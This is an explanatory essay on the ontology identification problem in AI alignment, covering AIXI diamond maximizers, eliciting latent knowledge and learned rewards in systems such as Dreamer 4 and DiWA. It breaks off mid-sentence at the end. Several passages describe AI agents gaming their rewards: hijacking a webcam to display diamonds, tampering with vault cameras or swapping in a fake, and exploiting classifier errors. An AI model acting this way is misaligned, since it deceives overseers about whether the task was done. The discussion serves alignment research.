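# What latent reward engineering reveals about the ontology identification problem

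## What is the ontology identification problem?

The ontology identification problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The problem is how to make an agent's objective refer to the intended things when the agent learns its own way of describing the world. The people who write the objective think in terms of diamonds, doors and other people, but the agent's internal description may contain nothing that anyone can recognize as a diamond, and its contents may change as the agent learns.

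Theorists began writing about the ontology identification problem around 2011, mostly considering hypothetical agents with unlimited computing power. Their usual example is an agent told to make or guard a diamond.

### A diamond in a vault

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of cameras, locks and motors. To choose between courses of action it has to predict where each one leads, and a world model does the predicting. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines this as a learned function $f_\theta$ that takes the present state and an action and returns a predicted next state and a predicted reward:

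$$(\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Camera frames are large, so most such models first compress an observation $o_t$ into a shorter vector of numbers, $z_t = \text{enc}(o_t)$, called the latent state, and make their predictions in terms of that vector. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the latent state is a continually updated summary of the environment, not just of the current observation. If someone left the vault with a heavy bag a minute ago, the latent state should differ from what it would have been if no one had, even though the camera now shows the same quiet room either way.

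An agent's ontology is the set of variables or concepts in which it represents the world. The owner's ontology includes diamonds and thieves, while the world model's may consist of a few hundred unlabeled numbers. *World Models* cautions that a world model is not a complete ontology of reality, since it keeps what helps prediction and action and drops the rest. If a glass copy looks the same as the diamond on every camera, and nothing the model has to predict ever depends on the difference, training does not push the model to represent it. The owner still cares about the difference, because the referent of the owner's goal, the thing in the world that the goal is about, is the diamond itself.

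De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) treats a goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state in the agent's ontology. To assign those numbers by hand, a programmer has to understand the states, which is usually possible if the programmer designed the ontology but often impossible if the agent learned it from experience. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes giving the agent descriptions of the structures that matter, which it would match against the model it learns. If nothing in the model fits a description, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case a later model contains a match.

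De Blanc also mentions that the programmer can avoid the difficulty by defining utility over percepts, the agent's raw sensory inputs. The set of possible input sequences stays the same however much the agent's theories change. The drawback of this approach is clearest in a thought experiment about making diamonds.

### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if it ran on an immensely powerful computer. He chose diamond because it is easy to define, whereas a failure to program human values might only reflect how complicated they are. Diamond is carbon in which each atom has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that arrangement.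 In a simplified version, the computer is outside the world it acts on and meets no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky suggests that the main difficulty left in that version is ontology identification.

*Ontology identification problem*, a companion article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, distinguishes two problems that programmers may face. In the first, "unknown substrate", they don't know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since there may be something underneath quarks. In the second, "unknown representation", they know exactly what diamonds are but don't know where to find them in the agent's model.

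AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, shows the trouble with representation in its purest form. AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are computer programs. It considers every program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints out predicted sense data and rewards, gives more weight to the ones that have predicted well, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. (A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.) To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, one would replace the reward with an amount of diamond $D$ and score each action $a$ by

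$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_h w(h)\, D(h, a)$$

where $h$ ranges over the programs and $w(h)$ is the weight of each. The weights cause no new difficulty. The trouble is $D$. Each program prints a predicted reward in a known place, so AIXI can just read it off. No program has to print an amount of diamond.

Some of these programs may well contain a model of the world accurate to the atom, but in an unknown format. Others may be far stranger, such as Arbital's hypothetical program that predicts AIXI's webcam by simulating a large universe, finding a superintelligent civilization in it and giving that civilization a motive to guess the next bit. To get an amount of diamond out of this program, $D$ would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilization, read its thoughts and find a concept that resembles diamond. $D$ would also need the civilization to have already calculated the amount.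 A general rule would have to handle this program and every other one that predicts well.

The programmers do understand the programs' outputs, so they could define the utility function over those and reward AIXI for pictures of diamonds on its webcam. This utility function would keep a fixed meaning, but it would reward pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds. An agent maximizing it would find it easier to build a device that takes over the webcam and displays diamonds for as long as possible than to make diamonds.

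### What happens when the physics is wrong

If arbitrary programs are too opaque, perhaps the agent should consider only hypotheses whose format is known in advance. Arbital describes such an agent, "AIXI-atomic", whose designers know about atoms but nothing about nuclei. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms, in which every atom is a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. $D$ is now trivial to write, since it only has to count the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens. Classical physics gets some ordinary phenomena wrong (it predicts that hot objects radiate unlimited ultraviolet energy), so the designers add ad hoc rules that reproduce everything they have observed. They also supply a fixed function that turns each simulated universe into predicted webcam data.

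If this agent runs in the actual universe, where atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, its webcam will eventually show experiments that reveal nuclear physics. A physicist would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons plus some electrons, and would go on counting diamonds as before. AIXI-atomic can't reach that conclusion, because all its hypotheses describe universes made of indivisible atoms. The simplest of these that fits the data is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside that computer. Arbital does not predict what it would do, and there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

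The article restates the failure in terms of preferences. An agent could believe in universes made of quarks but assign the same utility $c$ to everything that could happen in them. In the formula above, those universes would add the same amount to the score of every action, so they would never affect which action the agent chooses. It would behave exactly like an agent that gives quark universes zero probability. AIXI-atomic therefore cares, in effect, only about diamonds made of fundamental, indivisible carbon, which don't exist. Its utility function has failed to bind to the things its designers had in mind. Arbital uses the term "utility rebinding" for carrying an old goal over to a new theory, which a physicist does without effort. The article had no candidate formula for it.

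Writing $D$ in terms of quantum fields might not solve the problem, because, as Arbital notes, this picture of matter is less than a century old and may not be the last. More relevant to existing systems is the same article's point that no real agent would have the computing power to model everything atom by atom. It would model the world at several levels, thinking of wings when it designs an aircraft and of atoms when it does chemistry. Such an agent could discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. That would be enough to break a utility function tied to the old representation, so the problem should arise in ordinary learning.

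Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the Arbital page that the difficulty is an artifact of the thought experiment's example. Because diamond looks so simple, he argued, people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and point at the diamond in it, which everyone agrees won't work for any realistic goal. Serious proposals would define the goal indirectly, through a process that learns from perception what a word such as "programmer" refers to. If the physical theory changed, that process could run again or, more likely, the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics. Christiano granted that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

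The objection seems right as a criticism of hand-written utility functions, and almost nobody now proposes to build AI that way. But it moves the difficulty to the learning process, where something still has to ensure that the agent learns the intended referent from examples, rather than something that only looks the same in them.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth traces the problem to the model in a person's head. He treats the person as an idealized reasoner whose world model is a network of variables $X$ with causal links between them, and who chooses actions to maximize the expected value of a utility function $u(X)$. Very few of the variables are observations, such as the light that reaches the eye. The rest are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's moods, which the person infers. $u$ depends mostly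 on these latent variables. For example, the owner of the vault wants the diamond to be there and uses the camera image only as evidence of whether it is.

People may also never learn the state of what they care about. Someone can want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether the friend is. The desire is still about the friend, and a comforting false report would not satisfy it.

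*The Pointers Problem* then asks what functions of what variables, in the environment or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's world model. It also asks for a definition of "correspond" precise enough to give an AI as an objective. Without an answer, it is unclear what it would even mean for an AI to learn that person's values, because the inputs to those values are undefined outside the person's head.

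Wentworth gives one example in which a person's feedback misrepresents their values, and a harder one in which the values concern something that doesn't exist. In the first, an AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide that the pictures don't show. The person marks down only the worlds with mass graves in the news, so the AI learns that people prefer genocides to go unreported. The person's concept is sound, but the ranking is a poor estimate of what they value. In the second example, the person values the happiness of ghosts. More pictures or sensors wouldn't help, because nothing in the world corresponds to the concept. An AI could adopt the person's model in order to serve the ghosts, but it would then make bad predictions, and a better model would have no variable for the goal to refer to.

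Most human concepts, unlike ghosts, presumably correspond to something in the world. Wentworth gives the example of trees. They recur all over the Earth, and examining one gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different world model would probably notice the pattern. In a review below the essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out that its question is close to de Blanc's, except that it involves translation between two agents rather than one agent revising its world model. Kosoy also thinks the essay overlooks that people learn. A person's world model is better seen as a starting point for many possible hypotheses than as one fixed theory, which somewhat weakens the ghost example. Someone would still have to specify how the utility function applies to each of those hypotheses.

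Even if the vault's world model contains a variable that tracks the diamond perfectly, its builders may have no way to tell which of several hundred numbers, or which combination of them, that variable is.

### Matching one model to another

The vault example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which Christiano returned to the subject and called ontology identification a crucial sub-problem. In it, a predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good. Some of those plans may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a safe diamond *because* of the tampering, then the tampering must figure somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent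 knowledge means getting the predictor to report such facts.

Christiano and colleagues reserve "ontology identification" for the special case where the learned model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. They picture both models as Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables with rules for how likely each variable's values are, given the values of the variables it depends on. The human net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a separate node for every point in space that records what is there. The correspondence would then be a short procedure that goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human options covers those coordinates.

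The report calls a read-out that applies such functions a direct translator. A human simulator instead outputs what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly.

This definition is much narrower than Arbital's or Wentworth's because it covers only clear questions with clear answers. It includes a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake, but not someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because the right answer is then no longer obvious. It also excludes questions about ghosts. The restriction makes the problem easier to work on, and researchers don't need to address the unclear cases yet if no known method can handle even the clear ones.

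Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or to show that such functions exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each corresponds to reality, so a translator should map the predictor's variables to reality and then map reality to the human's variables. This is enough for constructing counterexamples, since one can pick cases where the right translation is obvious.

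In the textbook case of a mismatch between the two models, the AI works at a lower level than people do. People think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. AIXI-atomic is a similar story with the roles reversed, because the agent is stuck with the older physics. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful as simplified examples but do not consider them very likely. They also think a lower-level mismatch would probably be one of the easier ones to deal with, because scientists are good at tracing how new structures implement old ones.

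A mismatch can also run the other way. An AI might forecast events from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never mention what any individual wants or believes. Its predictions about what people will say could be excellent, but the individuals whose welfare it was meant to promote would be hard to find in its model.

The third possibility, which the authors call "messy", worried them "by far" the most. In this case, the AI's way of representing the world is neither higher-level nor lower-level than the human one, and may not consist of anything a person would recognize as an abstraction. Rules of thumb about how to think might be mixed with beliefs about particular things, or the model might reason directly over a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. The authors gave large language models as the closest existing example. Researchers who looked inside these models in 2021 could recognize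 some of the structures they found, but not a great many others.

That is weak evidence for the possibility Christiano and colleagues feared most. Unrecognized structure may only mean that nobody has understood it yet, and they say a more reassuring picture, in which models mostly share human concepts, is also plausible. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. They also had no worked example of a messy mismatch comparable to the examples of the atoms and the point-by-point map, which is one reason to look at what happens in systems that people have built.

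### Rewards on learned features

One of those systems does collect diamonds, though only in the video game Minecraft. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game after learning purely from recorded data, with no practice in the game itself. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They first train a world model on video. Then they attach a reward head, a small network that reads an internal vector $h_t$ of the model and predicts the rewards in the recordings, by minimizing

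$$-\sum_{n=0}^{L} \ln p_\theta(r_{t+n} \mid h_t)$$

where $r_{t+n}$ is the recorded reward $n$ steps later and $L$ is 8. Finally they train the agent's behavior inside the world model, on imagined sequences of play, to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can.

The reward head replaces the missing function $D$, so nobody has to find the diamond in $h_t$. Training finds some function of $h_t$ that fits the recorded rewards, which is roughly the indirect route that Christiano recommended instead of the diamond maximizer. Minecraft is also easier than the real world because its code defines what a diamond is and the game can supply correct labels. Nobody has to worry about what a diamond is ultimately made of.

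Someone training a reward head for a real vault has no such code to consult. If people label the data by watching the cameras, they will give a diamond and a convincing fake the same label. A head that responds to the look of a diamond then fits the data as well as one that responds to the diamond itself. The agent will seek whatever scores highest, including situations absent from the recordings. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raises the practical question in a comment under his essay *We need a field of reward function design*: given an unlabeled world model learned from scratch, which latent variables, if any, correspond to a human, or to human values?

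A reward head can also fail through ordinary generalization error, in which the training data did not cover a case and people can supply the labels that would fix it. If every recording was made in daylight, for example, the head may misjudge the vault at night, and a few hundred correctly labeled night scenes would probably correct this. Ontology mismatch occurs when the intended concept has no accessible counterpart in the model's variables, when the available labels cannot single out that counterpart, or when the concept has no settled meaning in those variables. With the convincing fake, the labels are inadequate, so adding more of the same footage, judged by the same people, would not correct the head.

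## How do engineers attach a goal to a learned representation?

A world model trained only to predict has no goal, so engineers must add one. They can train a reward head on recorded rewards, or a goal classifier on examples of success. They can also skip task-specific training and use an embedding reward. An embedding is the vector that a network assigns to an image or a piece of text, and the reward measures how similar the current observation's embedding is to that of a description or picture of the goal.

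### Reward heads

Dreamer 4 learns in three phases. In pretraining, which uses no rewards, Hafner and colleagues train the world model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video and the matching mouse and keyboard actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues had collected these recordings from paid players for *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. One network compresses each frame, and a larger one learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.

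During fine-tuning, the researchers add an input called an agent token at every time step to indicate the current task. There are 20 tasks, including cutting logs, crafting an iron pickaxe and mining a diamond. The network's output at the agent token is the vector $h_t$ that the reward head reads. Another small network, the policy head, reads the same vector and learns to predict what the human player did next. The world model keeps training on video prediction during this phase, so $h_t$ and the reward head are learned at the same time.

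The agent token can draw on everything else in the network, but nothing else can draw on it, because the world model might otherwise learn to predict diamonds whenever the task is to mine one. Half of the data consists of clips in which a player completes one of the tasks. To keep the world model from predicting success too often, Hafner and colleagues leave these clips out of the video-prediction training.

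In imagination training, they freeze the world model and the reward head. The world model generates imagined play from starting points in the recordings, the policy head chooses the actions, and the reward head scores each step. Since an imagined sequence has to stop somewhere, a value head learns to estimate how much reward would follow. Its training target at step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[\lambda\, G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_t\right]$$

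where $r_t$ is the reward head's prediction, $v_t$ is the value head's estimate, and $c_t$ is 0 if the game has ended and 1 otherwise. The number $\lambda$ sets how far the target relies on later imagined rewards instead of the current estimate. At the last imagined step, $T$, the target is simply the estimate $v_T$, which stands in for everything afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997, and at 20 steps per second this means that a reward counts for half as much if it comes about 12 seconds later.

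The policy head then becomes more likely to choose actions that led to a return of at least $v_t$, and less likely to choose the others. A penalty keeps the policy close to the behavior it learned from human players. The policy therefore maximizes the reward head's predictions about imagined states.

Freezing the world model also keeps the reward head's input stable. Hafner and colleagues mention that updating the whole network during imagination training works slightly better, but they would then also have to keep training the network on the recorded rewards, or the reward head could stop working. This is a small practical example of de Blanc's problem, in which a goal defined over one set of internal states loses its meaning when those states change.

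### Goal classifiers

Robots in the real world rarely come with recorded rewards. It is often easier to collect examples of a finished task, and a goal classifier needs little more than that. In *SERL*, a software package for training physical robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) use a classifier that takes an observation $s$, usually a camera image, and outputs the probability of an event $e$, the successful completion of the task. The reward is

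$$r(s) = \log p(e \mid s)$$

The reward is zero when the classifier is certain of success and becomes more negative as success looks less likely. People supply the positive and negative examples. The package also includes VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier during learning because a policy can find states that the classifier wrongly classifies as successful.

In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) instead attach the classifier to a world model's latent state. They train the world model on about six hours of "play", in which a person steers a simulated robot arm around a tabletop with no particular task, and then freeze the model. For each skill, such as opening a drawer, they take 50 expert demonstrations and convert every frame into a latent state of 2,048 numbers. They use the frames in which the task is complete as positive examples and a random 15% of the rest as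 negative ones.

The classifier consists of two small networks. One maps the latent state to a new embedding, and the other reads success or failure from that embedding. Chandra and colleagues train both by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

The contrastive term pulls the embeddings of matching examples together and pushes other pairs apart, and the cross-entropy term penalizes wrong answers. During imagined practice, the reward for taking action $a_t$ in latent state $z_t$ is the classifier's probability of success in the state that follows,

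$$R(z_t, a_t) = C(z_{t+1})$$

(The pseudocode in the appendix scores $z_t$ instead, which shifts the reward by one step.) The robot starts with a policy that imitates the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to collect more of this reward inside the world model, again with a penalty for differing too much from the original policy.

The average success rate over eight simulated skills rose from about 55% to 84% without further practice in the simulator. On validation data, 89% of the frames the classifier labeled as successes were successes, and it found 98% of the successful frames. An image classifier trained on the same demonstrations found just as many, but only 41% of its success labels were correct. The latent state evidently made success much easier to detect, probably because it summarizes what has happened over time and not just the current image.

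These numbers are weaker evidence about failed attempts. The demonstrations come from experts, so the negative examples are mostly moments before an expert succeeded. A policy in training can reach situations that no expert would, such as a drawer jammed halfway, and the classifier's training data doesn't show how to score them.

Chandra and colleagues also tried a version without a classifier. During training, they gave the world model the simulator's own description of the scene. They then decoded that description from the latent state and applied a hand-written reward function to it. This often worked better than the classifier. Of these methods, it is the closest to the translation that Christiano and colleagues had in mind, since it recovers a variable people understand, such as the position of the drawer, and uses it to define the goal. But it needs a simulator that can report the true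 position of everything, so they used the image-only version on a real robot.

The classifiers turned out to be reusable. Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, took the ones released with *DiWA* and used them, unchanged, to train a different kind of controller. Their base policy turns random noise into actions. They freeze this policy, the world model and the classifiers, and train only a small steering module that chooses the noise. They also make the reward all-or-nothing,

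$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the classifier predicts success in } s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so the module learns to spend as many imagined steps as possible in states that the classifier counts as successes. An imagined attempt ends once the classifier is more than 90% confident, which prevents the module from collecting reward long after it has finished the task.

When the module learned eight simulated tasks in sequence, average success rose from 63.7% to 74.8%. On a real robot arm with newly trained classifiers, success on three tasks rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points over a base policy that had succeeded about half the time. The robot did not practice physically in between, so the imagined successes carried over to the real world reasonably well in these tasks.

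A classifier can correctly judge a world model's imagined state and still be useless as a reward if the robot's actions would not lead to that state. Tharwat and colleagues used a general-purpose world model for one set of tasks it had never been trained on. To test it, they trained one policy to imitate real demonstrations and another to imitate the model's imagined replays of the same demonstrations. The first policy succeeded 74.9% of the time and the second 19.6%. The researchers therefore took the reward from the benchmark's own success signal instead of training a classifier on the model's latent states.

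### Embedding rewards

Reward heads and goal classifiers both need labels for the particular task. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tried to do without them in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that embed images and text in the same space. CLIP's training on captioned pictures gives an image and its own caption similar embeddings. To set a task, a person writes a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". If $\mathbf{g}$ is the embedding of that sentence and $\mathbf{s}$ is the embedding of the current camera image, both scaled to length 1, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

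$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g}$$

CLIP stays frozen, and the only labels are the captions it was trained on. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy in a simulator to maximize the match between the camera image and a sentence describing the goal.

Much of what CLIP encodes about an image, such as the background, has nothing to do with the task. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed a correction that uses a second, neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", with embedding $\mathbf{b}$. The direction from $\mathbf{b}$ to $\mathbf{g}$ should represent what kneeling adds. They project $\mathbf{s}$ onto the line $L$ through these two points and compute

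$$R_{\text{reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\, \text{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\rVert^2$$

With $\alpha = 1$, only the position along the line matters. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to the original reward, because $\lVert \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length 1.

A simulated humanoid learned five of the eight poses the researchers tried, including kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position, with a 100% success rate on each. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the recordings and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. All of these results used $\alpha = 0$. The correction brought the reward for kneeling closer to human judgments,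 but the humanoid experiments don't show that it improved the agents.

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid, which has round feet. They also suspect that CLIP can't distinguish the two arm poses well from ordinary standing. The humanoid learned to kneel every time with the largest public CLIP model and never with three smaller ones. The look of the simulation also mattered. With the simulator's default colors and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colors raised it to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. The definition of kneeling was the same throughout, so the reward evidently depended on more than the pose.

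Some planners use a similar measure inside a world model, with a picture as the goal. The user supplies a goal image $o_g$, and the planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that minimizes the squared distance between the latent state the world model predicts and the latent state of the goal,

$$J(a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}) = \left\lVert \hat{z}_{t+H} - \text{enc}(o_g) \right\rVert^2$$

If the vectors have length 1, minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing cosine similarity. Engineers don't have to train a reward, but the method works only if distances between latent states reflect the differences that matter for the task. For example, a plan that ends with a perfect fake diamond in the vault would match a picture of the real diamond exactly.

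Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarding DINO* that looking similar to the goal is not the same as making progress toward it, so they replace the similarity score with a trained one. Their method uses general-purpose embeddings from two frozen networks, one for images (DINOv3) and one for text. A small trainable reward head combines the embeddings of two camera views and a sentence describing the task, and outputs a single score.

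The labels come from hand-written reward functions in a simulator, which have access to the true positions of all the objects. Since only the order of the scores matters for this purpose, Krack and colleagues train on pairs of observations from the same task. If the scores are $s_0$ and $s_1$, the loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\frac{y\,(s_0 - s_1)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the simulator gives the first observation the higher reward and $-1$ if it gives it the lower one. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to pairs in the wrong order.

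After training on 24 simulated tasks, the network ordered more than 80% of new pairs correctly over most of the range of reward differences, but it did worse on pairs with the largest differences. Krack and colleagues explain that two states can look almost the same but have very different rewards, as when an object has just slipped from the gripper. On a task left out of training, closing a drawer, accuracy fell from 93% to 51%, which is about chance. The researchers attribute this to the simulator's nearly all-or-nothing reward for that task, and the network did considerably better on expert attempts alone.

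When they trained agents, they did not let this score define the goal. The agent's basic reward was the simulator's own signal of success, and the score $\phi$ only added hints along the way:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

A theorem guarantees that hints of this form don't change which policy is best, however bad the hints are, as long as $\phi$ depends only on the true state. Krack and colleagues point out that their $\phi$ depends on camera images, so two states that look identical get the same score even when they differ in something that matters. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly hold, although the cameras in their experiments usually showed everything relevant. Keeping the simulator's success signal, where one exists, is still a sensible precaution. A robot outside the simulator would need another way to tell when it had succeeded.

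### What does Dreamer 4's diamond reward refer to?

Dreamer 4 is a good case for asking what a learned reward is about, because Minecraft has its own success signal. The recordings come with a log of game events, which Hafner and colleagues use to label the 20 tasks. The reward is binary and sparse. For diamonds, it comes from the event behind a task they call `mine_diamond`, but they don't specify which log entry this is. A player breaks diamond ore with an iron pickaxe, then walks over the dropped diamond to pick it up, so the label could mark either breaking the block or collecting the diamond.

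Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 games of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. They gave it a fixed sequence of tasks, from cutting logs to mining diamonds. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of the games. When it succeeded, it took an average of 20.7 minutes, compared with about 20 for experienced human players.

Without imagination training, the agent never obtained a diamond, and it made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games, compared with 29.0% for the full agent. The full agent obtained only seven diamonds, so the pickaxe rates are better evidence that practicing against the reward head helped.

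The reward head might refer to the diamond itself, to the inventory record that says the player has one, or to the picture of a diamond on the screen. It has no direct access to the first two. It receives only $h_t$, which the network computes from video frames, past actions and the current task. It must therefore be responding to something visible in the video, perhaps the ore block breaking or the picture appearing in the inventory. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate which, and did not need to for their purposes.

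In the recordings, these things nearly always happen within a second or two of each other, so a reward head that tracked any one of them would fit the labels about equally well. They also stay together when the agent plays, because it can't use the mouse and keyboard to change the picture of the inventory without changing the inventory. AIXI could build a device that shows diamonds to its webcam, but a Minecraft agent that cared only about the picture would still have to find a diamond. What the reward head refers to therefore never has to be settled in the game.

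Minecraft lets users replace its images, so someone could make coal look like diamond. A reward head that relies on the image would then presumably reward the agent for coal. But the log would still record coal, so engineers could use it to label the new cases correctly and retrain the reward head. By the definitions used here, rewarding coal by mistake would be an ordinary generalization error.

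Even in the unmodified game, an agent can obtain a diamond without mining one. Hafner and colleagues report that an older agent got a few iron ingots by accident, for example from treasure chests, without making the tools it would normally need. Their evaluation counts items however the agent got them, but the reward labels are for particular tasks such as mining. An agent that found a diamond in a chest would therefore succeed under the evaluation but not under the reward labels.

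The agent practices inside the world model, which contains only latent states and the pictures the model can produce from them, with no actual diamond or inventory record. Hafner and colleagues note that the inventory items in these pictures are sometimes unclear or change over time. The reward head could therefore predict the reward for a diamond in an imagined game even though the same actions would not have produced one in the real game.

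The 0.7% success rate doesn't measure how often this happened. In 71% of the test games, the agent never made the iron pickaxe it needed to mine a diamond, so most of the failures came long before the diamond reward could have mattered.

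## How can ontology mismatch be told apart from ordinary generalization error?

One reward head might give a high reward to coal disguised as diamond in Minecraft, and another to a glass copy of the diamond in the vault. These failures differ in what would fix them, so watching the agent isn't enough to tell which is an ordinary generalization error and which is an ontology mismatch.

The distinction therefore depends on the particular world model and on the people and instruments that supply its labels. A glass copy that fools people watching a camera doesn't fool a jeweler with the right instruments, so hiring a jeweler can turn an ontology mismatch into an ordinary generalization error. Retraining the world model can have the same effect.

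### Five places where a reward can fail

A reward computed from latent states can fail in five places:

1. The latent state does not contain the variable that the goal is about.
2. The latent state contains the variable, but the reward ignores it.
3. Several functions of the latent state fit the labels, and training finds the wrong one.
4. The reward or the world model is slightly wrong, and a search over plans finds the error.
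5. The concept has no settled meaning in the model's terms.

If the model is frozen, a variable missing from its latent state is always an ontology mismatch, because no function of the latent state can depend on that variable.

When a reward ignores a variable that is present, people can often correct it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to attend to it. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

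$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits the demonstrations equally well. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations. This recovered the intended reward significantly better than random queries or passively collecting more data. The error was an ordinary one, although the robot did start with a list of candidate features that included distance from the laptop.

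When several functions fit the labels, the failure can be either ontology mismatch or ordinary generalization error. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients. Radiologists can label X-rays of untreated patients, so this is ordinary generalization error. The glass copy has the same structure, but people who see only the camera footage can't supply the labels.

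Search makes rare errors matter. Suppose a reward head badly overrates one plan in 10,000. Someone who tries ten plans will probably never notice, but a planner that scores 100,000 will find about ten overrated plans and probably choose one, because it picks the plan with the highest score. If people can see that the chosen plan is bad, they can label it, and the error counts as ordinary generalization error, though the planner may then find another overrated plan.

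Jade is an example of a concept without a settled meaning. Until the 1860s, mineralogists used the word for what turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the owner of a lump of jade in 1763 had asked an AI with a far better understanding of chemistry to keep it safe, and the AI considered a plan that would turn jadeite into nephrite. The owner's concept doesn't determine whether the jade would still be there afterwards. *The Pointers Problem* raises a similar difficulty about actions, since genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's picture of the world.

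### Three tests

Three questions help classify a failure. Can a probe decode the variable from the latent state? Could people remove the error by supplying additional correct labels? Would informed people agree on the right answer?

Decoding should be tested separately from performance because an agent can perform well without an accurate internal model of its environment. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) decoded states from three latent world models and checked their predicted dynamics, separately from the reward they earned. High reward did not imply that a model's latent dynamics matched the environment, particularly when the model learned from images.

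A failed probe may mean that the variable is absent or that the probe is too simple to read it. A very powerful probe may largely compute the variable itself. Researchers therefore often use linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activations. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), internal features typically responded to a single concept, but artificially changing one feature often affected many concepts. A variable that a probe can read may therefore be hard to control separately from others.

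The question about labels concerns the kind of label as well as the number. *The Pointers Problem* makes this point with a smiling face that may be only a fixed grin: more pictures of the same sort don't reveal which it is. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, make the requirement exact for a robot that shows a person two trajectories, $A$ and $B$, and asks which is better. In their model, the odds of each answer are given by

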